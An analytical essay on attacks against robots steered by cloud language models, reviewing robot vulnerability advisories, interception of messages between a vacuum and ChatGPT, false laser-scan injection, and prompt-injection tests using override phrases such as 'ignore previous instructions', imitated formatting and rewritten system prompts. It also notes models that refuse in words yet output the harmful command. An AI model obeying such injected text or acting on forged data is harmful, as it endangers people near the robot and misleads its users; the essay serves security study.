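The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, provides stronger evidence for the threat that Nagaraja and colleagues describe. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warns that the connection between operator and robot has no cryptographic protection against forged or altered messages. An attacker on the local network can route the traffic through their own machine, change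 it, disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

A second flaw lets anyone who joins the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch the cameras, steer the robot and manage its GPS and laser scanner without logging in. The notice covers version 5.5.0 of the control app and reports no fix. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already listed three other flaws in an earlier version, one of them critical.

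An attacker on the network can therefore read and alter traffic between the Vision 60 and its human operator, but the notice does not mention a cloud model. An operator who sees a false image may notice other signs that something is wrong, whereas a model may have no other information.

The best example of an exposed internet connection comes from ECOVACS, which makes robot vacuums and lawnmowers. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-52330* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, these robots did not properly check TLS certificates. An attacker on the network path could therefore read or change their encrypted traffic, possibly including firmware updates. The entry records that a proof of concept existed and lists the X5 Pro Plus vacuum as safe from version 1.38.0. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), the company's phone app had a similar flaw in the plugins for certain robots,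 which an attacker could use to steal login tokens.

A Wi-Fi password may not keep an attacker out either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* covers several series of vacuums that communicate with their base stations over an insecure Wi-Fi network. CERT@VDE, a German group that publishes industrial security advisories, notes that the network's password follows a predictable pattern and is easy to work out. The vacuums also installed software without checking its integrity, so someone who joined the network could send them a malicious update. ECOVACS lists corrected software versions for each series.

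### Access through the maker's cloud

An attacker may not need to be near the robot. Many consumer robots exchange messages with their owner's phone through the maker's servers, often through an MQTT broker. Programs receive messages by subscribing to a named topic and send them by publishing to one. The broker should check who is connecting and which robots' topics that person may use. Without the second check, one customer can reach other customers' robots.

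This seems to be roughly what happened with the DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera and microphone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo with a games controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how it communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. The servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

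Azdoufal reported the flaw to the news site The Verge. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the flaw to faulty authentication on DJI's servers and says DJI fixed it after he reported it.

Shark's vacuums had a similar flaw. A researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and found the certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud service. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that this certificate let its holder publish and subscribe to the topics of any Shark vacuum in the same Amazon region. According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 could use it to run commands on other vacuums with full privileges. Each certificate correctly proved that a genuine Shark vacuum was connecting, but Shark had given every vacuum permission to control the others.

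Modern Robotics & A.I. included the Shark flaw in a roundup of the week's security news in December 2026, but the case dates from earlier that year. CyberInsider reports that the maker, SharkNinja, acknowledged the flaw in March and had not fixed it when tokay0 published on 13 July. Both the December article and Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, date the fix to 20 July. SharkNinja describes the problem as "completely addressed". It made the fix in its cloud, so owners had nothing to install.

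The number of vacuums at risk is less clear. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region. Rogerson writes that about 674,000 of these devices responded to a command probe. Modern Robotics & A.I. says only that they sent the kind of reply linked to the command feature, and stresses that nobody hacked 674,000 vacuums. The takeover test involved two vacuums that tokay0 had bought.

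In April 2026, the security company IOActive reported in *From Skynet to AI Agents* that a human-supervised AI agent from Alias Robotics had examined three consumer robots: the Hookii Neomow lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Every Neomow contained the same MQTT login. From one mower, the agent reached the maker's broker, which still had its default administrator password. The agent listed 267 connected robots and, according to IOActive, confirmed that it could command any of them. IOActive does not describe moving a stranger's mower.

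IOActive contacted all three makers. The only reply it quotes is from Hypershell, the exoskeleton's maker, which said it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". IOActive and Alias both sell robot security, and the article ends by offering IOActive's services, so its claim that AI has removed the need for expertise in hacking robots deserves some caution. The shared login and default password are more specific findings that would be serious regardless of who found them.

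A maker can also deliberately build in remote access. GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Firmware* lists an undocumented channel in the Go1, an older robot dog, through which Unitree or anyone else with the right access key could take complete control of the robot.

Unlike interception, access through the cloud can reach a whole fleet from anywhere, and TLS does not stop it, because the attacker connects to the server as an apparently legitimate user. But it may be less suited to falsifying sensor data than a man-in-the-middle attack, which can replace a true reading with a false one. An attacker who can only publish through the broker can add messages in another robot's name but cannot block that robot's own messages. If an attacker did this to the delivery robot at the stairs, the edge server would receive both the false reading of 0.4 metres and the true one of 1.6 metres, and software that compared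 successive readings could detect the conflict.

The attacker could avoid this conflict by using cloud access to take over the robot and change its readings at the source. The commands tokay0 ran on a second Shark vacuum suggest this would have been possible there. But none of these accounts describes anyone sending false sensor data, and an attacker who can already command the robot has little reason to do so.

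### How common these flaws are

Researchers found these flaws in products they had chosen to examine, so the cases do not show what share of robots is vulnerable. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a broader database on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it includes publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of 1,134 assessed flaws, 897 (79%) could be exploited over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required the attacker to touch the hardware.

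The database has 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 (65%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but describes this as its own analysis, not a record of attacks.

These are percentages of known flaws, not of robots. One popular, cheap robot may account for many entries, while robots that nobody has examined don't appear at all. Makers may also have fixed some of the flaws counted as unfixed but never announced it. A flaw that requires no login usually lets an attacker take over a robot or its server, which is different from the interception that Nagaraja and colleagues describe.

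The security company VicOne helped build the database. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the related Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells security analysis to robot makers, so it benefits if robots look insecure. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it could more easily influence the group's judgements, such as which flaws threaten safety, than its count of flaws that require no login.

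### The missing test with a cloud model

None of the audits reports changing a camera image, range reading or status message on its way to a cloud model and then observing the model's response. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closest to claiming this, writing that their AI agent demonstrated the feasibility of spoofing telemetry. However, they showed only how someone might attempt it, and they withheld the login that such an attack on Unitree's broker would have needed.

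The gap exists partly because most of these products don't use a cloud model to decide where to go. According to CyberInsider, Shark's vacuums use Amazon's service for remote control, mapping, scheduling and the phone app. False data sent to that service might spoil a map, but no language model would turn it into a plan. The G1's chatbot is the closest thing to a cloud AI link in any of the audits, but its connection to the robot's movements is unknown.

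A robot that plans with a cloud model is often a commercial machine with third-party software added. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, set up their own video stream from a Unitree G1 to their own server. An audit of the robot as sold covers the robot itself but not that added link, which may be better or worse protected than Unitree's. The audit is still relevant to the link's security, because an intruder on the robot can alter the data before the added software encrypts it.

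The audits therefore support only part of the attack on the delivery robot. They make it plausible that someone near an unpatched robot, or with access to its maker's servers, could gain the control needed to falsify its telemetry, but they don't show how a model would respond to the false data.

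## Interception between a vacuum robot and ChatGPT

*From Prompts to Motors* (Shaikh, Varol and Virkki, 2025) connected a robot vacuum to ChatGPT and altered the messages in both directions, a kind of test the audits lack. It reports that an attacker could override the motor commands and deceive the user. But programs normally reach ChatGPT over TLS, which should prevent anyone from altering the messages, so the study's value depends on how the attacker got access to them.

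### The robot and its messages

Shaikh and colleagues first simulated the exchange between robot and model on a command line, then assembled a tabletop version, and finally built a physical robot. They linked a commercial vacuum to ChatGPT through a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. To recognise objects, they used YOLOv8, a program that marks each object it finds in a camera image and gives it a label and a confidence score.

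The robot and the model exchanged messages in JSON, a text format that stores information in named fields. For example, one field might list the obstacles ahead, and a field in the reply might name the next command. Programs can read these messages easily, but attackers can also tamper with them easily, because they can change one value without editing an image or understanding a paragraph of prose.

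The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts only text, so the robot must have described its surroundings in words, at least when it used that model. If an attacker deletes an obstacle from a text description, the model has no image to check the description against, whereas the model in the delivery robot example could compare a false floor reading with a camera image.

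Shaikh and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who knows part of the system. Huang and colleagues define this as an attacker who might know which language model the robot uses and how it requests plans, but has no access to the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. In Shaikh and colleagues' study, the attacker can also intercept, insert and change the JSON messages. Someone with that access could probably learn the robot's command names by watching it clean for a while.

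The abstract doesn't specify which attacks the researchers ran on the finished robot and which they ran only in the earlier phases. A survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists the work under a slightly different subtitle and labels its evaluation "system experiments", while it labels a study of printed signs "real robot". This matters because a simulation can show that a false message produces an unsafe command, but not whether the vacuum's bumper would keep the robot from carrying it out.

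### Altering what the model receives

Two of the four attacks change the model's input, and Shaikh and colleagues call both prompt injection. Huang and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as changes to the sensor data and requests that the robot sends. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, gives the example of an attacker suppressing information about obstacles.

Suppose the vacuum is heading for a phone cable on the floor. YOLOv8 detects the cable, and the Raspberry Pi adds it to the list of obstacles in the next message to ChatGPT. The attacker deletes that entry. ChatGPT receives an empty list and tells the robot to continue, which is correct given the message it received. If the user asks why the vacuum ran over the cable, ChatGPT may reply that the path was clear.

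Deleting an obstacle is closer to state poisoning than to prompt injection, so training a model to ignore suspicious instructions would not help. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better either, since it has no direct view of the cable. It could detect the deletion only from a contradiction with other data, such as a previous message that placed the cable half a metre away. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to delete the cable from every message that mentions it.

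If an attacker changes the user's request to stop the vacuum into a request to keep cleaning, the model has no reason to refuse, because it receives an ordinary instruction that appears to come from its user. Getting the model to do something obviously dangerous is harder, because it may recognise the danger.

The operator's instructions can also affect the outcome. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (2024) tested GPT-4o as the controller of a simulated robot and found that it detected more hostile inputs when its prompt was carefully designed. A better prompt might help against a strange new instruction, but it can't restore a cable that is missing from the data ChatGPT receives.

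### Altering what the model returns

The other two attacks change the model's output. In an example from Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT returns the command `stop_cleaning()`, but the attacker replaces it with `continue_cleaning()` before it reaches the motors, so the robot keeps cleaning instead of stopping.

Safety training does not protect this vacuum against interception, because it affects only which replies the model is likely to produce. The model has no influence on a reply once it has left the provider's server.

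This attack also takes much less work than jailbreaking a model. In RoboPAIR, one of the attacks behind Nagaraja and colleagues' operator chain, one language model repeatedly rewrites the attacker's prompt while another checks that the robot can run the resulting commands. Huang and colleagues note that such methods can be slow and costly because they need many queries. A man in the middle can write a valid command directly. A filter would let `continue_cleaning()` through because, like "move forward", it is harmless in most situations.

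The model can still affect the result if the attacker replaces only stop commands. The attacker then has to wait for ChatGPT to send one, and some models may do that more often than others. An attacker who replaces whole replies doesn't have to wait.

Replacing one stop command may not be enough, because the robot's next message would report that it is still cleaning, and ChatGPT might tell it to stop again. The attacker would have to replace the second command too, or change the robot's report so that it appears to have stopped. The longer this continues, the more false messages the attacker has to keep consistent.

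A language model could help the attacker keep a hijacked session going. *SoK* describes Net-GPT, a 2023 attack on the connection between a drone and its control station. Net-GPT used a language model to write messages that fitted the exchange so far, so the attacker could impersonate one side and maintain the session. The abstract of the vacuum study does not give the duration of any attack, so it is unclear whether Shaikh and colleagues had to do this.

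The attacker can also use only commands that the vacuum accepts, which might be limited to starting, stopping, turning and returning to its dock. Many robot vacuums have bumpers and drop sensors, which could still stop the machine if the Raspberry Pi sends its commands through the original controller. The abstract reports "unsafe robot behavior" but does not specify what the vacuum did or whether these sensors were active.

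### False feedback to the user

A reply from ChatGPT can contain a command for the robot and a sentence for the user, and an attacker can change either alone. Shaikh and colleagues report that an attacker could send the user deceptive feedback, and *SoK* also lists this among the study's results.

In the stop-cleaning example, the attacker might not need to change ChatGPT's message to the user. ChatGPT could send the stop command with the message "I have stopped cleaning." If the attacker replaces only the command, the message becomes false and reassures the user. The attacker would have to change the message only if it might expose the attack, such as "I'm stopping because there is a cable in the way. Please move it."

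This false feedback misleads the person who could switch the robot off, whereas the false action status that Nagaraja and colleagues describe misleads the software that sends the next command. It would not fool someone in the same room for long, because they can hear the vacuum running, but someone checking on it by phone from work may have only the message to rely on.

The user might also blame the wrong cause when the robot's words and movements disagree. Huang and colleagues describe a weakness, exposed by the BadRobot attacks, in which a model may refuse a harmful request in words but still output the command to carry it out. To the user, this looks the same as a replaced command.

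An investigator could tell the two apart by comparing logs from both ends of the link, as with the altered floor reading. With only the Pi's log, the investigator would see an unsafe command that appeared to come from ChatGPT and would probably blame the model.

### Whether the link was encrypted

OpenAI's programming interface uses HTTPS, which sends web traffic over an encrypted TLS connection, and the standard software for calling it checks the server's certificate by default. An attacker could not read the JSON messages on such a connection or replace a command unnoticed. Shaikh and colleagues' attacker must therefore have exploited a gap in this protection or changed the messages at a point that TLS did not cover.

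Huang and colleagues and *SoK* both place the attacker between the robot and the cloud model. If there was no separate edge server, the edge-cloud link would run from the Raspberry Pi over Wi-Fi and the internet to OpenAI. Neither survey mentions whether this link was encrypted, and neither does the abstract, although it criticises earlier research for assuming that communication channels are secure. Researchers could set up such an experiment in at least three ways, and the results would mean something different in each.

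The messages travelled unencrypted. The abstract mentions a "Raspberry Pi–hosted ChatGPT application programming interface", which could mean that the Pi ran a small local service that passed requests on to OpenAI. Other parts of the system might then have sent the Pi plain text over the local network, even if the Pi's connection to OpenAI used TLS. In that case, the study would show the danger of leaving a local connection unprotected, which the builder could fix by encrypting it.

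The Raspberry Pi accepted the attacker's certificate. Developers sometimes set this up deliberately so they can inspect their own encrypted traffic. If that was the case here, the results would apply to robots that fail to check certificates. The ECOVACS robots had this flaw, and the Unitree G1 appears to have it too, based on its chatbot's code.

**The attack software ran on the Raspberry Pi.** TLS would then make no difference, as with an intruder on an edge server. But an attacker who controlled the Pi could probably command the motors directly and would have little need to intercept anything.

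In all three cases, the study would show what attackers can do once they can rewrite messages, but not that they can gain that ability on a normal ChatGPT connection. The abstract's claim that a "remote attacker" can override motor commands therefore needs qualifying, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the robot but does need a way around TLS.

The vacuum's original security may also be a poor guide to the security of the link to ChatGPT, which the researchers added themselves. Wada, a hobbyist who tested a Roomba, found that its only open network port carried MQTT inside TLS. The robot rejected default passwords and refused further connections after two or three failed attempts. Wada tested only one robot, but software added to such a vacuum could easily be less secure than the vacuum itself.

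### What an attacker could do despite TLS

An attacker might cause the same movement without breaking the encryption. If a vacuum cleans until it receives a stop command, an attacker who blocks the connection before that command arrives will keep it cleaning. The attacker couldn't read the command, but might guess from the traffic when the robot was active. *SoK* cites research that identified cleaning sessions and household routines from the size and timing of a robot vacuum's encrypted messages.

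Working TLS would still stop the attacker from forging the reassuring message, so the user would receive an error or no answer and might go and look. In this example, TLS does more to prevent the deception than to prevent the unwanted cleaning.

An attacker can also get around TLS by changing the model's instructions before the robot sends them. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot that holds conversations through a cloud model. Its software runs on a connected PC and includes a settings page where the owner can choose the robot's personality. The personality includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of each session.

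When this page was switched on, other devices on the same network could reach it without logging in. The researchers saved and applied a new personality with two web requests in less than two seconds. The robot answered in French after they did this from the PC itself and in Spanish after they did it from another device. The change persisted after a restart. The robot sent the false instructions to the cloud over its own connection, so encrypting that connection would not have prevented this attack.

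The attacker must be able to reach the settings page, which some Wi-Fi networks prevent by stopping wireless devices from contacting one another. But the missing login may be common in similar software. Akingbola and colleagues surveyed 59 public code repositories and found 11 genuine applications whose source code they could check, ten of which had the same flaw. The researchers caution that this does not measure how common the flaw is in commercial products, but it is relevant to robots with home-made controllers like the vacuum's Raspberry Pi.

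### Which results depend on the model

The abstract of the vacuum study gives no success rates and no separate results for the three models, so it does not show whether GPT-4 resisted the input attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer ones may respond differently to altered input, but the attacks on the output do not depend on the model's age.

The Reachy Mini experiment shows a similar contrast in a more recent system. Before changing the settings, Akingbola and colleagues tried 11 prompt injections through the robot's conversation interface, including attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt, use tools without permission and accept a false identity. The model resisted all 11, but both attacks on the settings succeeded. The researchers note that 11 handwritten prompts are a small test and that an automated search might have found one that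 worked.

Even the attacks on the settings worked only if the model followed its new system prompt. Speaking French or Spanish is harmless, so the experiment does not show whether the model would also have followed dangerous instructions. An attacker who replaces a motor command does not need the model to follow any instructions.

| What the attacker changes | The model's part in the attack | Could a newer model help? |
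|---|---|---|
| Obstacle information sent to the model | Plans from an incomplete description | Only if it notices a conflict with other data |
| A request or instruction sent to the model | Decides whether to follow it | Yes, if the instruction looks suspicious or dangerous |
| The system prompt in the robot's settings | Follows the new standing instructions | Yes, if it refuses the harmful ones |
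| The command in the model's reply | None | No |
| The message to the user in the model's reply | None | No |

The last two rows apply to any model if the attacker can rewrite its replies and the robot accepts them without further checks. The outcome in the first row depends on what other data the model receives and how much weight it gives each source. A vacuum that sends only a list of obstacles is an easy target in this respect because it gives the model little to compare.

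## False range readings passed to a language model

Unlike the vacuum study, Dorzhiev's *RIPA*, a preprint from June 2026, gives success rates for state poisoning. Dorzhiev fed false range readings to a language model that steered a simulated robot, and the robot changed its movement in all 90 attempts.

The perfect score mostly reflects how Dorzhiev built the controller and how much access the attacker had, rather than a serious weakness in the model.

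### From laser scan to movement

The robot is a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled machine common in teaching and research. It runs ROS 2 in a simulator called Gazebo. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs on DeepSeek's own servers, so every decision depends on a cloud model. One decision takes five steps:

1. A laser scan gives 360 distances, one for each degree around the robot.
2. A program groups them into eight sectors of 45 readings each and labels each sector as clear or close.
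3. The program writes the labels into the system prompt as a short description of the surroundings.
4. The model replies with one of three actions: move forward, turn left or stop.
5. The controller converts the action into a speed command for the wheels.

In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), a program turns a four-legged robot's laser range data into a list of openings in the room, with the width and distance of each. A language model then uses the list to choose a movement.

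Condensing range readings into a word makes them easier for a language model to use but also removes signs of forgery. A real wall produces 45 slightly different distances, while a crude fake might repeat one number 45 times. Both become "close", so the model can't tell them apart.

An attacker who controls the scan can change only how the system prompt describes the robot's surroundings. If each of the eight sectors has two possible labels, the attacker can choose among 256 descriptions, but can't add a sentence or change the robot's task. Dorzhiev therefore goes too far in arguing that control over the scan amounts to control over the content of the system prompt.

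### Four scans and the model's replies

Dorzhiev used 3.5 metres for a clear reading and 0.3 metres for a false obstacle, and ran each of the four scans 30 times.

| Scan | Front sector | Other seven sectors | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | Move forward |
| False obstacle ahead | 0.3 m | 3.5 m | Turn left, 30 of 30 |
| False obstacles all around | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | Stop, 30 of 30 |
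| Clear front, everything else blocked | 3.5 m | 0.3 m | Stop, 30 of 30 |

The second and third replies are sensible. A careful human driver who knew only the eight labels would also turn away from an obstacle ahead and stop if obstacles surrounded the robot.

On the last scan, the robot stopped although the way ahead was clear. Dorzhiev attributes this to a "boxed-in" rule that outweighs a single free path. An attacker could therefore immobilise the robot without faking an obstacle in front of it. The same rule might also strand a robot in a real alcove when nobody is attacking it. Dorzhiev describes a threshold effect, but the scans contain only zero, one, seven or eight blocked sectors, so they don't show where the threshold lies.

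All three attacks add false obstacles. To make the delivery robot drive down the stairs, an attacker would instead have to hide a real danger. Dorzhiev did not test this as an attack, but the run without an attack is a close substitute. In that run, the model received eight labels indicating clear space and drove forward. It would have received the same labels if an attacker had hidden a wall.

### Why the attack always worked

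The attacker in this experiment can publish messages on the robot's internal network. *Privadome* (2022) explains that any program can publish on any topic when ROS 2's security features are off. Dorzhiev's attacker uses this to publish false laser scans, but could publish wheel commands just as easily. An attacker who wanted to stop the robot could send it a stop command without involving the language model.

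The controller also did nothing to verify the scan, such as comparing it with another sensor or the previous scan. Even a simple comparison would have exposed the false data. If every distance drops from 3.5 metres to 0.3 between two scans, the robot appears to have moved closer to walls on all sides at once. At half a metre per second, it would need more than six seconds to get that close to even one wall. Dorzhiev acknowledges that a 100% attack success rate is to be expected with a controller like this.

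The rate is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, shows that an attack's success rate is not evidence of a weakness if the attack would succeed as often against a sound system. Given the same false readings, an ideal model would also have turned left when they showed an obstacle ahead and stopped when they showed obstacles close by in all eight sectors. Only the scan with the clear front could distinguish a better model from a worse one, and Dorzhiev tried it on just one model.

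The test was also easier than a real attack because the simulated scanner was not running. On a working robot, genuine scans would keep arriving on the same topic as the false ones. If the scanner published five scans a second, the attacker published fifty, and the controller used the latest one whenever it built a prompt, about 9% of prompts would contain true readings. The robot might then start and stop erratically.

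A language model may act on bad data even when it has been warned about it. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes another simulated system, in which a model planned tasks for a team of robots. The researchers introduced eight faults, such as a corrupted coordinate. Without an enforced check, the model sent out all eight faulty steps, and six of them set a robot in motion. Even when the system flagged the coordinate as corrupted, the model tried to estimate the position from the surrounding text and sent the rover anyway. These were faults rather than attacks, but the results suggest that a warning in the prompt is a weak safeguard. A program that refused any step without a valid position stopped the perception faults in every run.

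### The case for forging the scan

In reply to the objection that an attacker could simply send wheel commands, Dorzhiev argues that a false scan can be harder to detect. After a false scan, the real controller issues the command, which is a normal response to the data in the log. A monitor that checks only commands would find nothing wrong, though it might catch a command from an unknown sender.

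This is a good argument when a robot protects its commands better than its sensor data. It also fits the threat model published by ROS 2's developers, who expect most robots to contain more than one component that the others shouldn't trust. For example, a third-party laser driver might have permission to publish scans but not wheel commands, so a malicious update to that driver could carry out Dorzhiev's attack and would have no easier option. However, Dorzhiev's robot had no such restrictions and no monitor, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the advantage of attacking sensor data instead of commands.

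Robots without language models are also vulnerable to false sensor data, so replacing the language model with an ordinary planner would not remove the problem. Troha (2026), writing for Georgia Tech, reports that Jun Ueda and Hyukbin Kwon found a way to hijack mobile robots with false data without triggering any alarms. Their method exploits symmetries in how the robots move. Kessler and Bader (2026), in *Investigating Data Injection and Localization Spoofing in ROS2 Mobile Robotics*, examine how injected data threatens the software that works out a robot's position.

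The objection also fails for an attacker who has no network access and deceives the laser scanner itself. This attacker can't publish a wheel command and can only influence the robot by corrupting its sensor data. Many scanners measure distance by timing a pulse of light. An echo from 3.5 metres away returns after about 23 nanoseconds, and one from 0.3 metres after about 2. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, describes how an attacker can detect the scanner's pulses with a light sensor and send back pulses with a chosen delay, which creates false points in the scan.

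The effect would then depend heavily on how the software condenses the scan. If it labels a sector by its nearest reading, one false point out of 45 can make the whole sector count as close. If it uses the average, one reading of 0.3 metres among 44 readings of 3.5 metres lowers the result only to about 3.4 metres, and the label stays the same. Using the nearest reading is safer around real obstacles, such as a thin table leg, but makes false obstacles easier to create. Dorzhiev replaced whole scans, so the experiment does not show how the two methods compare when only a few points are false.

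### Instructions in text and speech

Dorzhiev also tested three versions of prompt injection on the simulated robot. The robot had orders to go to zone A, and the attacker added text to send it to zone B instead. The first version told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The second put the new order on a separate line that resembled a system message. The third imitated the formatting marks that separate instructions from other text in a chat model's input. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on five models.

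| Model | Parameters | Direct override | False system line | Imitated formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The smallest model and the one with 70 billion parameters failed every time, while two models in between ignored the direct override. Dorzhiev suggests, though the experiment did not test this, that training taught those two models to distrust phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but not orders disguised by layout.

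We can't tell from the table whether size matters, because it has only one model of each size and the models come from different families with different training. Dorzhiev also accessed DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service and the other four models through another host. As Dorzhiev acknowledges, the results show only that size alone does not protect a model. Four of the five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

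For the speech test, Dorzhiev turned the three texts into synthetic speech and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the direct override and the false system line in all 30 runs, and the imitated formatting in 29, with the other run timing out. Whisper garbled the formatting marks so badly that the word error rate for that text was 92%, yet the attack worked more often than it had with clean text. Dorzhiev concludes that the model responded to the meaning rather than the marks. But all 30 runs of each version used the same transcript, so they don't show how often the attack would work with another voice or in a noisy room.

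Dorzhiev's filter for hostile text stopped the attacks it was designed for, but reworded versions got past it in about 10% of trials. Other attacks need no network access. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes printed signs that redirect robots, and Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, use short spoken alerts to make them halt.

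### How many runs are enough

The imitated formatting seemed to work on DeepSeek-V4-Flash every time after five runs, but its success rate after 100 runs was 61%. Dorzhiev takes this as a warning about security studies with very few trials and notes that RoboPAIR used five per condition.

Dorzhiev counted timeouts as failures when calculating the 61% success rate. In 15 of the 100 runs, the model took longer than the eight-second limit to answer, and in another 24 the attack failed for other reasons. Without the timeouts, the attack succeeded in 61 of 85 runs, or 72%. The 61% describes how the whole system performed on a busy day, while the 72% is a better estimate of how the model responds to false readings.

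Five successes in a row are not very surprising for an attack that works 61% or 72% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance is 0.61⁵, or about 8%, at the lower rate and about 19% at the higher rate.

A common way of calculating error bars would hide this uncertainty. It estimates the standard error of a success rate *p* from *n* runs as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is zero when every run succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars are usually too narrow for small tests of language models. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. When every run succeeds, the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which gives the following results:

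| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 89% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

The first interval includes 61%, so the five-run and 100-run results are consistent. The mistake was to read five out of five as "always". Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs but used only 30 for each range attack.

More runs of the range attack might not have added much, though. Dorzhiev ran it at temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable next word instead of choosing partly at random. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that answers from hosted models can still vary at this setting, but only in the few cases where two options are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that small differences in computation hardly affected probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.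 If "stop" is by far the most probable answer when seven sectors are close, 30 identical prompts will give 30 identical answers, which amount to little more than one observation.

Repeating one attack also doesn't show how well a different one would work. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) separates the consistency of each attack from the variation between attacks by running 384 different attacks 50 times each. The number 384 comes from the standard formula for estimating a rate to within five percentage points. Dorzhiev's range test has three different attacks, so it gives a firm answer for those three obstacle patterns but no estimate for others an attacker might choose.

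A success rate also depends on what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers can compare two rates only if both measure the same thing. In one of their examples, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A robot that consults its model every few seconds gives an attacker many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 61% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed about 94% of the time.

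Whether a timeout counts as a successful attack also depends on the attacker's goal. It is a failure if the attacker wants to send the robot to zone B, but it may be a success if the attacker wants to delay the robot, since the robot waits eight seconds for an answer and then stands still.

### Limits of the experiment

*RIPA* is a preprint by a single author, and all its experiments ran in simulation. The range attack was tested in an even simpler setup, without a live simulated scanner or sensor noise. The author, Dorzhiev, plans to repeat the test with live scans in the simulator.

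The attack also requires the DDS security features to be off. Turning them on would not stop someone who makes the laser itself misread distances, which is a reason to also check reported values against independent predictions, as in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026).

Dorzhiev used the same system prompt for every model. Different wording might change the results, especially for the scan with one clear sector, where telling the robot to take any free path could be enough to keep it moving. None of the false scans came with a camera image that contradicted it, so the experiment did not test whether a model would act on a false floor reading when a picture showed stairs.

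## Altered images on the way to the cloud

The delivery robot's picture of the stairs would conflict with a false floor reading, so the attacker may have to change the picture too. If the attacker replaced it with an old picture of a corridor, an operator watching the video might notice. An adversarial perturbation avoids this problem because it changes the model's output while the picture looks the same to a person.

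### How a small change can alter the answer

To a model, an image is a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. The attacker looks for a change *δ* to the image *x* that makes the model *f* as wrong as possible without moving any value by more than a limit *ε*:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*

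Here *y* is the right answer, and the loss *L* grows as the model's answer moves away from *y*. Researchers often set *ε* to 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between no brightness and full brightness. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

A linear model shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results to get a score for "stairs". To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts *ε* wherever the weight is positive and adds *ε* wherever it is negative. The score then falls by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001, that is:

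8/255 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7

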